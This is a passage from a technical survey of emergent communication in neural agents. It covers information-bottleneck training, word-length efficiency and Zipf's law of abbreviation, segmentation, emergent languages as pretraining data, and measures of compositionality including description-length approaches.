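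Tucker and colleagues compared codebooks of 9 and 100 vectors in a task where the target could be anywhere. With 100 vectors, VQ-VIB agents came close to the reward of agents with continuous messages, while one-hot senders gained much less from the larger vocabulary. VQ-VIB agents with 100 vectors also did better than those with 9 at complexities below log₂ 9 (3.17 bits), where 9 messages could have carried the same amount of information. Starting with a large vocabulary and penalizing complexity therefore worked better than starting with a small vocabulary.

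The comparison with one-hot senders is less certain, because the complexity figures are upper bounds and the bound differs by type of sender. For one-hot senders, q is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the curves may overstate the complexity of codes that use only a few symbols.

The experimenters also set λ_C to zero and varied λ_I. Agents with a higher λ_I learned faster and reached higher rewards with every type of sender. A likely reason is that the training method passed gradients to the sender from the decoder but not from the receiver, so the decoder gave the sender direct information about how to improve its messages.

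### Colour naming with and without the information terms

For colours, the receiver had to tell a target from one distractor, and the sender had 330 possible messages, one for each chip of the World Color Survey. The experimenters trained the agents with little or no penalty on complexity and then increased it step by step, producing a series of codes from complex to simple. For each of the survey's 110 languages, they found the most similar code in the series. The table shows the average dissimilarity and the average distance from the information bottleneck curve, which they call efficiency loss.

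| 2022 results | Dissimilarity to human languages | Efficiency loss, bits |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, full objective | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot, full objective | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB, utility alone | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Optimal systems, calculated without agents | 0.18 | 0 |

One-hot senders matched human languages as closely as VQ-VIB did, so the resemblance comes from the objective, not the codebook. However, VQ-VIB achieved higher utility at the same complexity.

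The difference between 0.16 and 0.42 arises partly because training with the full objective produced codes at many levels of complexity, so each language had a good chance of closely matching one of them. Agents trained on utility alone settled in a narrow range of complexity, and languages outside that range had no match. The 2025 paper reports a similar gap, 0.151 for VQ-VIB against 0.42 for one-hot agents trained on utility alone. Agents trained without the information terms varied in complexity only if the experimenters gave them codebooks of different sizes.

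The supplement also reports training without a lasting cost on complexity, in which one-hot codes had a complexity of about 2.3 bits with no reward for informativeness and 3.0 bits with λ_I at 1. With any positive λ_I, the best possible code would have used a separate message for every chip, giving a complexity of 8.4 bits. The agents' codes were far less complex than that, as Chaabouni and colleagues had found for agents trained on utility alone. One-hot agents often failed to learn without a complexity cost, so a small one was applied during the first 30 passes through the data, and it may have had a lasting effect.

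### New kinds of images

Colours form a small, closed set, so the 2025 paper tested a larger domain using ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs. About 36 English speakers had named each photograph in their own words, and taking the most common name for each gave 442 different names. The experimenters picked a fifth of these names at random and trained agents only on the matching photographs. They then tested the agents on photographs for which nobody had used any of the chosen names.

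During training, the two candidate photographs always had different most-common names, so agents could succeed every time with one message per name. Informativeness required more detail, and that detail helped agents distinguish kinds of photographs they had never seen. Agents with a higher λ_I identified these new kinds more accurately, and for all types of sender, accuracy closely followed how well the decoder could reconstruct the image. In a harder test with 32 candidates, VQ-VIB agents whose messages combined four codebook vectors were right about 60% of the time, over three times as often as one-hot agents.

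The researchers then compared the agents' messages with English words, using GloVe vectors, which represent words by how they occur together in text. They fitted a linear translation between the messages and these vectors, and had a simulated English speaker name photographs for the agents' receiver. Accuracy improved as the agents' code became more informative and levelled off once it was as informative as English.

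They also measured whether pairs of photographs close together in one space were close in the other. This correlation started near zero, peaked when the code was about as informative as English, and fell as the code became more informative. So more detail kept helping the agents with new images, but past that point it made their code less like English. The experimenters take this as evidence that limiting complexity improves the match between the two spaces. But they varied λ_I and kept λ_C at 0.01 for most agents, so they did not directly test the effect of a larger penalty on complexity.

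### Context that both agents can see

In a variant of the 2022 colour game, the sender saw the distractor as well as the target. The sender made finer distinctions among oranges and yellows when the distractor was orange, and among purples when the distractor was purple. A shared context works like the bits the receiver already knows in the number game. One word can therefore stand for different things in different scenes, so a smaller lexicon should be enough.

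*Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) examined the lexicons that develop under these conditions. Both agents saw two similar objects from the same photograph, such as two baseball players, and only the sender knew which was the target. The researchers trained 270 pairs with different weights and gave each sender 3,000 possible messages. Afterwards they showed each sender single objects without context and compared its messages with the names in ManyNames. English speakers used about 400 names, with a complexity of about 5 bits.

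| Weights (utility, informativeness, complexity) | Accuracy in context | Difference from English, words | Difference from English, bits | Dissimilarity to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 559 | 1.76 | 0.84 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 1,687 | 2.80 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.58 | 381 | 5.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.005, 0.98, 0.015 | 0.72 | 22 | 1.48 | 0.55 |

Agents trained on utility alone were the most successful in context, but their lexicon was very unlike that of English. The weights in the last row gave the best match to English. With those weights, the number of words was close to that of English, but the difference in complexity from English was only slightly smaller than with utility alone.

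Gualdoni and colleagues conclude that informativeness is the main driver of human-like codes, and that utility and complexity need small but positive weights. The weights are hard to interpret because they multiply quantities measured in different units. At the best weights, going from chance to perfect accuracy offsets less than a quarter of a bit of complexity. Utility might still have mattered more than this suggests, since every pair of agents first trained on utility alone and the experimenters changed the weights from there.

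All 270 pairs had a shared context, so their results cannot show whether context makes a lexicon smaller. Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2026), in *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*, trained agents with and without a shared context. The sender had to describe a concept, such as "blue circle", from ten examples, and the receiver had to pick ten other examples out from ten distractors. The sender saw either only its examples or also distractors that differed from the concept in the same attributes as the receiver's distractors did. The training objective penalized message length rather than bits.

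Across six sets of concepts, agents with shared context were right 93% to 98% of the time on new concepts, against 79% to 94% for agents without it. Their messages were also much shorter, averaging about 4 symbols against 10 to 17. Taken out of context, their messages removed only 41% to 52% of the uncertainty about the concept, against 83% to 99% for the other agents. The receivers evidently got the rest of the information from the distractors.

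However, the agents with shared context had larger lexicons on average in all six sets, for example 902 distinct messages against 517 in a test with 1,460 concepts. Kobrock and colleagues suggest that many of these messages were redundant variants, such as one that repeats a symbol three times and another that repeats it four times with the same meaning.

The number of messages fell when the sender reasoned about the receiver. The sender scored each message from training by how a copy of the receiver would respond, minus a penalty for length, and chose the message with the highest score. In the test with 1,460 concepts, agents trained with shared context then needed only 155 messages, and their accuracy hardly changed. For agents trained without context, the same reasoning lowered accuracy in five of the six sets. Shared context alone thus reduced the information in each message, but a smaller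 lexicon also required a sender that chose among equivalent messages. The length penalty may partly explain the smaller lexicon, because it favours the shortest of several synonyms.

### How much the objective builds in

Agents trained on the information bottleneck objective ended up close to the information bottleneck curve. This shows that the training method works, but it is not independent evidence that communication leads to efficient codes. The VQ-VIB codes were closer to the curve than human languages are.

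Other choices also favoured human-like results. The colour agents received inputs in a colour space modelled on human vision, with frequencies estimated from human data. Tucker and colleagues focused on the values of λ_C that gave the same range of complexity as human languages. They also added a small penalty on message entropy to choose between equally good codes, which, according to the 2025 paper, "biased agents towards more human-like naming systems". Gualdoni and colleagues selected their best weights by comparing the results with English, the only language they tested.

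Tucker and colleagues defend the approach by noting that earlier researchers, such as Chaabouni and colleagues, had to adjust the environment instead. A single weight with a clear meaning is arguably better to adjust. There is also separate evidence that human languages are near the curve in several domains, which justifies using the objective as a model of human language but doesn't explain how speakers would come to follow it.

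Gualdoni and colleagues respond to a narrower concern, that their agents saw photographs through a network already trained on human labels. They argue that those labels are much coarser than the names in ManyNames, and that most of their 270 agent pairs developed lexicons unlike English despite using the same network. This second result shows that the network was not enough to produce a human-like lexicon, but also how much the outcome depended on the choice of weights.

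The results on new images are harder to attribute to the training objective, which did not refer to the test photographs or to English. Informativeness still improved accuracy on the photographs, and the match with English was best when the agents' language was about as informative as English. A remaining problem is that the training compares the sender's meaning directly with the receiver's reconstruction, whereas human speakers cannot see what their listeners have understood. The 2025 paper raises this problem and suggests studying agents that must succeed at many tasks at once. In the driving example, a passenger who had to help with turning as well as with staying straight would have a practical reason to describe the angle more fully.

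## Message length and how often a message is used

Because message entropy does not count symbols, a code can have the lowest entropy that the task allows and still use far more symbols than necessary. Suppose there are four meanings with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the sender writes its messages in zeros and ones. Each code in the table gives every meaning its own message, so they all have the same entropy:

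$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac14\times2+\tfrac18\times3+\tfrac18\times3=1.75 \text{ bits}$$

| Code | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | Average length, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages for frequent meanings | 0 | 10 | 110 | 111 | 1.75 |
| Fixed length | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Long messages for frequent meanings | 111 | 110 | 10 | 0 | 2.625 |
| Fixed length after 28 zeros | 0…000 | 0…001 | 0…010 | 0…011 | 30 |

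The first code is optimal, because no binary code can average fewer than 1.75 symbols here if the receiver has to work out from the symbols alone where each message ends. The third averages 50% more symbols than the first. The zeros in the last code carry no information, but they make each message fifteen times as long as in the second.

### The law of abbreviation

In human languages, the words people use most tend to be short. Linguists call this Zipf's law of abbreviation, after George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in 1935. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2025) reports evidence covering 986 languages, or 14% of those spoken today. *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort* (Kanwal, Smith and colleagues) reports that the same pattern occurs in animal communication and in programming languages. Zipf explained it as a compromise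 between the need to be understood and the wish to save effort.

A rival proposal from 2011 was that a word's length depends more on how predictable it is in context than on its frequency. *The optimality of word lengths* (Petrini and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies found this relation to be weaker and did not find it in every language they tested.

The law does not by itself prove that speakers are saving effort. If someone types at random and the space bar ends each word, any particular short word will still appear more often than any particular long one. Random typing is therefore a useful baseline for emergent languages, along with the optimal code.

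### The longest messages for the most frequent inputs

*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether neural networks would develop a code that follows Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency for more frequent words to be shorter. In its reconstruction game, the receiver had to identify which of 1,000 inputs the sender had seen. The most frequent input came up in 13% of rounds, the second most frequent came up half as often, the third a third as often, and so on, which is roughly how word frequencies fall off in human languages.

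The sender wrote one symbol at a time until it produced an end symbol or reached the length limit. The experimenters tried vocabularies of 3 to 1,000 symbols, including the end symbol, and limits of 2 to 30 symbols. They analysed pairs of agents that identified more than 99% of the inputs. The table gives the average message length for the 30-symbol limit, weighted by how often each message occurs.

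| Vocabulary | Optimal code | Random typing | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

For comparison, the 1,000 most frequent English words have an average length of 3.68.

In this game, a deterministic sender can succeed every time only by giving each input its own message. Every perfect code therefore has the same entropy, about 7.5 bits, which is the minimum for the task. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, a message of the maximum length could carry 153 bits. The agents' codes had about the lowest entropy possible, even though their messages were about as long as the game allowed.

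With vocabularies of 5, 10 and 40 symbols, the most frequent inputs got the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law. To test whether this was chance, the experimenters randomly reassigned the lengths to the inputs 100,000 times. The average length, weighted by input frequency, was significantly higher in the real codes than in the reshuffled ones. With 1,000 symbols, length was unrelated to frequency because nearly every message was the maximum length. An earlier survey of human and animal communication had found no system that significantly reversed the law.

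### Why the messages grow

Before training, senders produced messages about as long as random typing would, so the tendency towards long messages does not come from the sender's initial state. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore fed messages from different codes to 50 untrained receivers and measured how far apart each receiver's internal states were after reading them. The trained agents' messages produced the most widely separated states, while human words separated them poorly. Messages that produce well-separated states should be easier for the receiver to learn. Since the sender was not penalized for extra symbols, training did not push it to shorten its messages. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that people in Kanwal's 2017 experiment also favoured longer messages when length took no extra effort.

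The comparison of internal states is suggestive, but the codes differed in more than length. For example, the agents' messages often repeated the same symbol many times, unlike human words. It is also less clear why frequent inputs should get the longest messages. This may be because they contribute most to the loss, so training separates them most strongly.

The entropy bonus may also lengthen messages. When a sender has learned to end a message at a certain point, the end symbol has a high probability there, and the bonus lowers it. Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, reduced the bonus at later positions and got shorter messages. Frequent inputs still tended to get longer messages than rare ones, so the bonus does not explain the reversal. Chaabouni and colleagues also found their main results with other training methods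 whenever those methods succeeded.

### Length penalties and early guesses

The obvious remedy is to penalize length. Chaabouni and colleagues added α|m| to the loss, where |m| is the number of symbols in the message and α is the penalty per symbol. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and α at 0.5, the average length fell from 29.40 to 7.22, and the code followed the law of abbreviation, though it was still about twice as long as English. The penalty made training slower and less likely to succeed, and with a large enough α training failed altogether.

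Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, got closer to human word lengths by changing both agents. They first looked for the symbols that mattered in the usual long messages, by replacing one symbol at a time with a random one and checking whether the receiver's answer changed. Only 11% of the symbols passed this test, an average of 3.3 per message, and they were all at the end. The informative parts alone followed the law of abbreviation. (The test may miss some information, because replacing one of several copies of a symbol need not change the answer.)

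The "lazy" sender is penalized for message length only once the agents communicate accurately. The penalty per symbol is the accuracy raised to the power of 45, divided by 10. At an accuracy of 0.90, it is less than 1% of its maximum, and at 0.99 it is 64%. The agents can therefore explore long messages early in training and shorten them later.

Their "impatient" receiver guesses the input after every symbol. For a message of n symbols, the loss is the average over all the guesses:

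$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(o_k,l)$$

Here o_k is the guess after k symbols and l is the correct answer. An early correct guess lowers the loss, so information moves to the front of the message. The table compares the results for 1,000 inputs and 40 symbols.

| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency | Informative symbols per message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.91 | 3.33 |
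| Lazy sender, impatient receiver | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| Four human languages, average | 3.55 | not measured |
| Optimal code | 2.29 | 1.96 |

The impatient receiver alone produced the law of abbreviation, but the messages settled at around 20 symbols. They may have stayed this long because the loss is averaged over the symbols in a message, which rewards padding at the end. For example, if the loss is 2 after the first symbol and 0 after every later one, the average loss is 1 for a message of 2 symbols and 0.1 for a message of 20. Some useless symbols remained at the end even with a lazy sender.

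The lazy sender alone hardly shortened the messages. With a standard receiver, the information is at the end of the message, so shortening the message removes it. Accuracy then drops, and so does the penalty on length. The simple penalty used by Chaabouni and colleagues did shorten messages with a standard receiver, perhaps because it was at least five times as high and did not drop when accuracy did.

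*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) also rewards early reconstruction, but gives later guesses more weight because a receiver cannot know every detail after one symbol. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), agents communicated the numbers from 1 to 5, and a length penalty shortened their messages with little loss of accuracy.

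*CtD* reports that, without such measures, networks that write messages one symbol at a time still typically use the maximum length, whether they train with Gumbel-Softmax or with rounding. Many researchers avoid the problem by using single symbols or messages of a fixed length.

### Noise in the sender's memory

A length penalty is an external pressure, like the physical effort of speaking. Ueda and Washio asked whether limits inside the agents could have the same effect, since people can hold only a limited number of words in mind before saying them. They used a game with 256 inputs and 40 symbols. During training, they added noise to the sender's or the receiver's memory at each step, or to the channel, where it replaced some symbols with others.

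They measured the rank correlation between input frequency and message length. It is positive if frequent inputs get longer messages and negative if they get shorter ones, as the law of abbreviation predicts.

| Noise | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.327 |
| Sender's memory, weak to strong | 0.113, 0.109, 0.008 |
| Receiver's memory, weak to strong | 0.273, 0.280, 0.268 |
| Channel, 1%, 5% and 10% of symbols | 0.261, 0.236, 0.249 |

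Only noise in the sender made much difference, and even the strongest noise removed the reversed pattern without producing the law. Ueda and Washio suggest that noise builds up as the sender writes, which makes long, consistent messages difficult. Noise in the receiver's memory mostly affects what it read first, and the first half of a message carried less of the information anyway. Channel noise made the messages more redundant, as one would expect if repetition protects against errors.

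These results rest on few runs. With the strongest sender noise, only 6 of 32 pairs learned the game. The experimenters also penalized messages above 30 symbols to help training, which they acknowledge fits poorly with their aim of doing without a length penalty.

### A cost for unpredictable messages

Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, located the problem in the training objective. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a network that turns an input into an internal code and reconstructs the input from it. It pays a penalty when the codes stray from a reference distribution called the prior. In a beta-VAE, the weight β sets the size of the penalty. If the message is the internal code, the agents maximise

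$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log R(x|m)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(S(m|x)\,\|\,P(m)\big)\right]$$

where S(m|x) is the sender's probability for a message, R(x|m) is the probability that the receiver gives to the right input, and P(m) is the prior. The average divergence is the familiar upper bound on the complexity I(x;m), here for whole sequences.

Ueda and Taniguchi showed that the usual objective is equivalent to one with a hidden prior in which every possible message is equally likely. This prior strongly favours long messages because there are far more of them. With 40 symbols, each extra position multiplies the number of messages by 39, so 97% of all possible messages have the maximum length.

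But a uniform prior alone adds the same constant for every message, so it cannot affect training. It favours longer messages only when combined with a reward for randomness, such as the entropy bonus. The prior also does not fully explain why a length penalty works. By this account, short messages become more common than long ones only if α exceeds the natural logarithm of 39, about 3.66, yet Chaabouni and colleagues got much shorter messages with α at 0.5. Ueda and Taniguchi present their account as an addition to the earlier explanations and expect both the prior and the design of the networks to matter.

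They address this with a prior that the receiver learns. The receiver predicts each symbol from those before it, as a language model does, and the agents incur a penalty for symbols to which it assigns low probability. Psycholinguists measure this improbability as surprisal, and according to one theory, people need more effort to process words with higher surprisal.

Ueda and Taniguchi repeated the game with 1,000 inputs of unequal frequency, using vocabularies of 5 to 40 symbols. Frequent inputs tended to get shorter messages, even with no direct penalty for length. Larger vocabularies still led to longer messages, probably because the end symbol is less likely to come up by chance early in training.

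The learned prior penalizes the number of bits in a message rather than the number of symbols. If the receiver's predictions are perfect and the sender is deterministic, a message that occurs 13% of the time takes 2.9 bits at any length, because padding that the receiver can predict adds no bits. The shorter messages must therefore result partly from how the agents learn, as well as from the objective.

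### Word-like segments

Predictability can also reveal units within a message. After the letters "appl" in English, there are few possibilities for the next letter, but after a complete word there are many. The linguist Zellig Harris noticed in 1955 that word boundaries tend to fall where the number of possible next letters rises. In information-theoretic terms, one measures the branching entropy, which is the entropy of the next symbol after a given string. It usually falls as the string gets longer, so a rise suggests a boundary. An algorithm can use this to divide any text into segments, including random text, so finding segments does not show that they mean anything. In a study from 2023, Ueda and colleagues proposed three checks for objects described by attributes and values:

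- Messages should contain more segments when objects have more attributes.
- The language should contain more distinct segments when each attribute has more values.
- Similar objects should have similar messages to a greater degree when one compares messages segment by segment than when one compares them symbol by symbol.

Emergent languages trained with the usual objective failed all three checks. Ueda and Taniguchi then tried the learned prior on 4,096 objects, described in five ways that ranged from two attributes with 64 values each to twelve attributes with two values each. The resulting languages passed the first two checks but failed the third, although similar objects got more similar messages than before by both measures. Ueda and Taniguchi suspect that the same segment may have several spellings, which would make it look like several segments.

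Languages trained with a fixed prior that favours short messages did not pass the first two checks, so a preference for short messages was not enough. Ueda and Taniguchi hypothesise that the receiver needs some unpredictable symbols to learn the value of each attribute, while the penalty on surprisal makes the symbols in between predictable. This would create the rises in branching entropy. The second result depends on how large a rise counts as a boundary, and it weakened at the highest threshold they tried.

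*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* compared branching entropy with byte-pair encoding, which builds segments by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. On artificial languages with known structure, branching entropy worked less well when messages contained random symbols. The paper then studied agents with only eight symbols, too few to give every attribute value its own. Their languages often expressed two grammatical attributes in one unit, as the Spanish ending "-amos" expresses both person and tense.

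### Emergent languages as training text

A practical way to test whether an emergent language resembles human language is to pretrain a language model on it. Boldt and Mortensen introduced XferBench, a benchmark for this, in 2024. A small model with about 60 million parameters trains first on 15 million symbols of the emergent language, then on 2 million tokens of a human language. The score is its average prediction error over ten human languages, so lower is better.

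In a 2025 search for better game settings, Boldt and Mortensen found that the strongest predictor of the benchmark score was the entropy of single symbols in the emergent text. Across the runs with randomly chosen settings, entropy and prediction error had a correlation of −0.57. Low-entropy text almost always did badly, while high-entropy text did well only some of the time. When they searched for settings that maximised entropy directly, the resulting languages were good training text, but clearly worse than those from a search on the benchmark score.

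These findings suggest that a simpler code is not always better. If agents tend towards the simplest code that solves their task, an easy task will produce poor training text. Boldt and Mortensen therefore recommend using vocabularies of about 10,000 symbols and tasks that require a lot of information. The best agents used roughly 1,000 of those symbols, while only one of eight systems in an earlier collection had used more than 70.

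Their best emergent languages were more useful than all earlier ones they tested and more useful than Hindi, but much less useful than the other human languages. The comparison with Hindi means less than it seems to because the benchmark splits Hindi into more tokens. The same text took 2.1 million tokens in Hindi and 0.9 million in French, so a fixed number of tokens contained much less Hindi. This is probably also why the Hindi text had an entropy of only about 7 bits per token, against about 11 for the other languages. With a different method of splitting, Hindi, French and Mandarin all scored about the same.

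Even the best emergent languages differed from human ones in their symbol frequencies. Human languages have a long tail of rare words, whereas the agents used many symbols about equally often and the rest hardly at all. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this partly to the game, in which all inputs were equally likely. Chaabouni and colleagues had recommended unequal frequencies in 2019 because they are universal in human language. The agents could end their messages early, but after training every message ran to the maximum length.

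## Measuring compositionality by description length

Suppose the inputs are 16 equally likely objects, covering every combination of four colours and four shapes, and each message is two symbols from a vocabulary of four. There are 16 possible messages, one for each object. In a compositional code, the first symbol could give the colour and the second the shape. The table shows an arbitrary code, which matches messages to objects at random.

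| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | aa | cd | db | cc |
| Green | dc | ad | ca | da |
| Blue | bc | ba | cb | dd |
| Yellow | ac | ab | bd | bb |

As with the nine coloured shapes earlier, both codes have the same message entropy, log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so we cannot use it to distinguish them.

The arbitrary code takes more bits to write down than the compositional one. It needs a table with 16 entries, each naming one of 16 objects, which takes 16 × 4 = 64 bits. The compositional code needs four entries for colours and four for shapes at 2 bits each, which takes 8 × 2 = 16 bits, plus a short rule for reading them. The gap widens quickly in larger worlds. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the arbitrary code takes about 133,000 bits and the compositional one about 1,330.

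A code with a shorter description can have longer messages. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of binary messages that describe five colours and five shapes. An arbitrary code needs 5 digits per message, and a compositional one needs 6, three for each attribute. But an agent has to store 25 items for the arbitrary code and only 10 for the compositional one.

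Resnick and colleagues define a language as compositional if its grammar has fewer rules and intermediate symbols in total than the language has possible strings. By this count, a grammar of size 11 generates the 16 messages above. But the definition considers only strings, so it can't distinguish the compositional code from the arbitrary one, which uses the same 16 strings. A useful measure must account for what the messages mean.

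### Five common measures

Topographic similarity is the rank correlation, over all 120 pairs of objects, between the distance separating two objects and the distance separating their messages. The distance between objects is the number of attributes in which they differ, and the distance between messages is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. In the compositional code, objects that differ in one attribute always have messages that differ in one symbol, so the correlation is 1.

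Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added two measures that look for particular kinds of composition. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message is informative about a single attribute. For position j, let a₁ be the attribute that shares the most information with the symbol s_j, and a₂ the runner-up. For messages of L symbols,

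$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1)-I(s_j;a_2)}{H(s_j)}$$

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but ignores order. It replaces the symbol in each position with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

Residual entropy, from Resnick and colleagues, starts by assigning every position in the message to one of the attributes. It then measures how uncertain each attribute remains for someone who sees only its own positions:

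$$\text{re} = \min_{p}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{H(a_i\,|\,m[p_i])}{H(a_i)}$$

Here N is the number of attributes, m[p_i] is the part of the message assigned to attribute i, and the minimum is over all assignments p. A score of 0 means the language is fully compositional, and 1 means the positions carry no information about their attributes.

Andreas introduced tree reconstruction error in 2019 to measure how well the messages can be rebuilt from parts. The researcher specifies how each input breaks down into parts, such as red and circle, and how to combine them. A search then finds the representation of each part that makes the rebuilt messages as close as possible to the real ones, and the remaining distance is the error. For the 16 objects, a simple version assigns one symbol to each colour and one to each shape, joins them in a fixed order, and counts the wrong symbols per message.

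The next table gives all five measures for four codes. The second code has eight symbols, four for colours and four for shapes. The colour comes first for half of the objects, in a checkerboard pattern, and the shape comes first for the rest. In the third code, the first symbol gives the colour, and the second gives the shape shifted by a number of steps that depends on the colour. The last code is the arbitrary one above.

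| Code | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag of symbols | Residual entropy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, then shape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour and shape in varying order | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Colour, then shifted shape | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Arbitrary | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 1 |

The first code scores lower than the arbitrary one on bag-of-symbols disentanglement because each symbol stands for a colour in one position and a shape in the other. Symbol counts that ignore position are therefore no more informative about one attribute than the other. If colours and shapes had separate symbols, the score would be 1.

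Positional disentanglement has the opposite weakness. It gives the varying-order code 0, although anyone who knows the eight symbols can read every message. This code also scores lower on topographic similarity, because swapping two symbols counts as two changes. A middling topographic similarity does not show what kind of structure a code has. Chaabouni and colleagues criticized the measure for this in 2020, when it was already standard.

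Residual entropy is hard to compute for long messages because it requires a search over the ways to divide a message's digits among the attributes. The agents of Resnick and colleagues described six attributes with up to 25 binary digits, and even 24 digits can be divided among six attributes in about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways. Positional disentanglement avoids this search by examining one position at a time.

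The reconstruction error depends on the rule that the researcher supplies. If the rule fixes the order, the varying-order code does no better than the arbitrary one. If the rule allowed either order, the varying-order code's error would be 0. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, object to reconstruction measures because the researcher chooses the parts and often the form of the rule as well.

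The measures are also only weakly correlated on codes that agents develop. Across Chaabouni and colleagues' successful training runs, topographic similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with positional disentanglement and 0.38 with bag-of-symbols disentanglement. The rank correlation between the two disentanglement measures was 0.31.

An intermediate score can hide how a code works, as in one of these codes, which had a positional disentanglement of 0.70. The inputs had two attributes with 100 values each, and the messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The researchers kept one position intact, shuffled the other two across messages, and checked what the receiver still got right. The third symbol alone was enough for 89% of the values of one attribute, and the second symbol alone for 68% of the other. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but it resolved ambiguities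 in both attributes, raising accuracy on each to 100% when combined with the corresponding symbol.

Researchers still do not agree on how to measure compositionality. *CtD* reports five measures, including both kinds of disentanglement, and Peters and colleagues list comparing results as an open problem.

### The shortest program

Each of the five measures detects a particular kind of regularity, while description length captures any regularity that makes the code shorter to write down. Its theoretical basis is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a typical string of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y.

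Elmoznino and colleagues use these quantities to define the compositionality of a language:

$$C = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z|W)}$$

Z is the list of meanings, here the objects, and W is the list of messages the sender gives for them. The numerator is the length of a description of the objects from scratch. The denominator is the length of a description of the objects for someone who already has the messages. This second description includes how to interpret the messages and a correction for anything they leave out.

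In the example, K(Z) is 16 × 4 = 64 bits. With the arbitrary code, decoding the messages requires the full table, so K(Z|W) is also 64 bits and C is 1. With the compositional code, K(Z|W) is 16 bits and C is 4. These figures ignore the fixed length of the program around the tables, which would far exceed the difference in a world this small but matters little in a large one.

The same count gives about 4 for the varying-order code and for the one with shifted shapes, since each needs only eight entries and an extra instruction. This seems right for the varying-order code. It is more debatable for the shifted code, because the second symbol has no meaning without the first. The definition requires a short rule for interpreting messages, but it doesn't require each part to mean something by itself.

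A code can also score above 1 without combining any parts. Suppose the sender sends one symbol for the colour and leaves out the shape. The colour table takes 8 bits and the missing shapes take 16 × 2 = 32 bits, so C is 64/40, or 1.6. The code therefore scores as more compositional than an arbitrary code that identifies every object. For this reason, one should interpret C alongside how well the agents communicate.

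Elmoznino and colleagues argue that the absolute values of C are meaningful and that those of topographic similarity are not. Their claim holds best for a value of 1, which means the messages do not shorten the description at all. The highest value depends on the game. A code with one symbol per attribute reaches 4 with four colours and four shapes, but 100 with a hundred of each, so a score of 3 would be close to the maximum in the small game and very low in the large one.

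A broader version of the definition covers cases where no messages are given, such as the internal activity of a network or a brain. W is then whatever sequence of discrete symbols gives the shortest total description of Z. That description has four parts: the statistics of the symbols, the sequences themselves, the function that interprets them, and the corrections for its errors. C is the total length divided by the combined length of the last two parts. Elmoznino and colleagues computed this version only for artificial data whose generating program they knew.

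Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning no program can find it for every object. If one could, a short program could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That string would have a description much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that prints an object is an upper limit on the object's complexity, but in general one cannot prove that no shorter program exists.

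### From prediction to description length

To estimate K(Z|W), Elmoznino and colleagues use prequential coding, a method that Blier and Ollivier applied to deep networks in 2018. It measures how quickly a network learns to interpret the messages, and it works like this:

1. Start with an untrained network and a list of messages with their objects.
2. Have the network predict the next object from its message. If it gives the right object a probability p, add −log₂ p bits to the total.
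3. Train the network on all the pairs so far, including this one.
4. Repeat until the list ends.

The estimate is the sum of these costs:

$$K(Z|W)\approx\sum_{i}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(z_i\,|\,w_i)$$

where θ_{i−1} stands for the network after training on the first i − 1 pairs. The method works because someone with the messages, the same untrained network and the same training procedure could use this many bits to recover the objects. They would decode the first object, train on it, make the same prediction for the next, and so on. Nobody has to transmit the trained network's weights.

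With the arbitrary code, earlier pairs do not help to predict later ones, so each of the 16 objects takes 4 bits, for a total of 64. (A learner that used the fact that no object occurs twice could reduce this to 44 bits, but the figure for K(Z) would then have to be correspondingly lower.) With the compositional code, a learner that already assumes one symbol per attribute needs 2 bits the first time each colour or shape symbol appears, and none after that. The eight symbols therefore take 16 bits in total, the same as the two tables.

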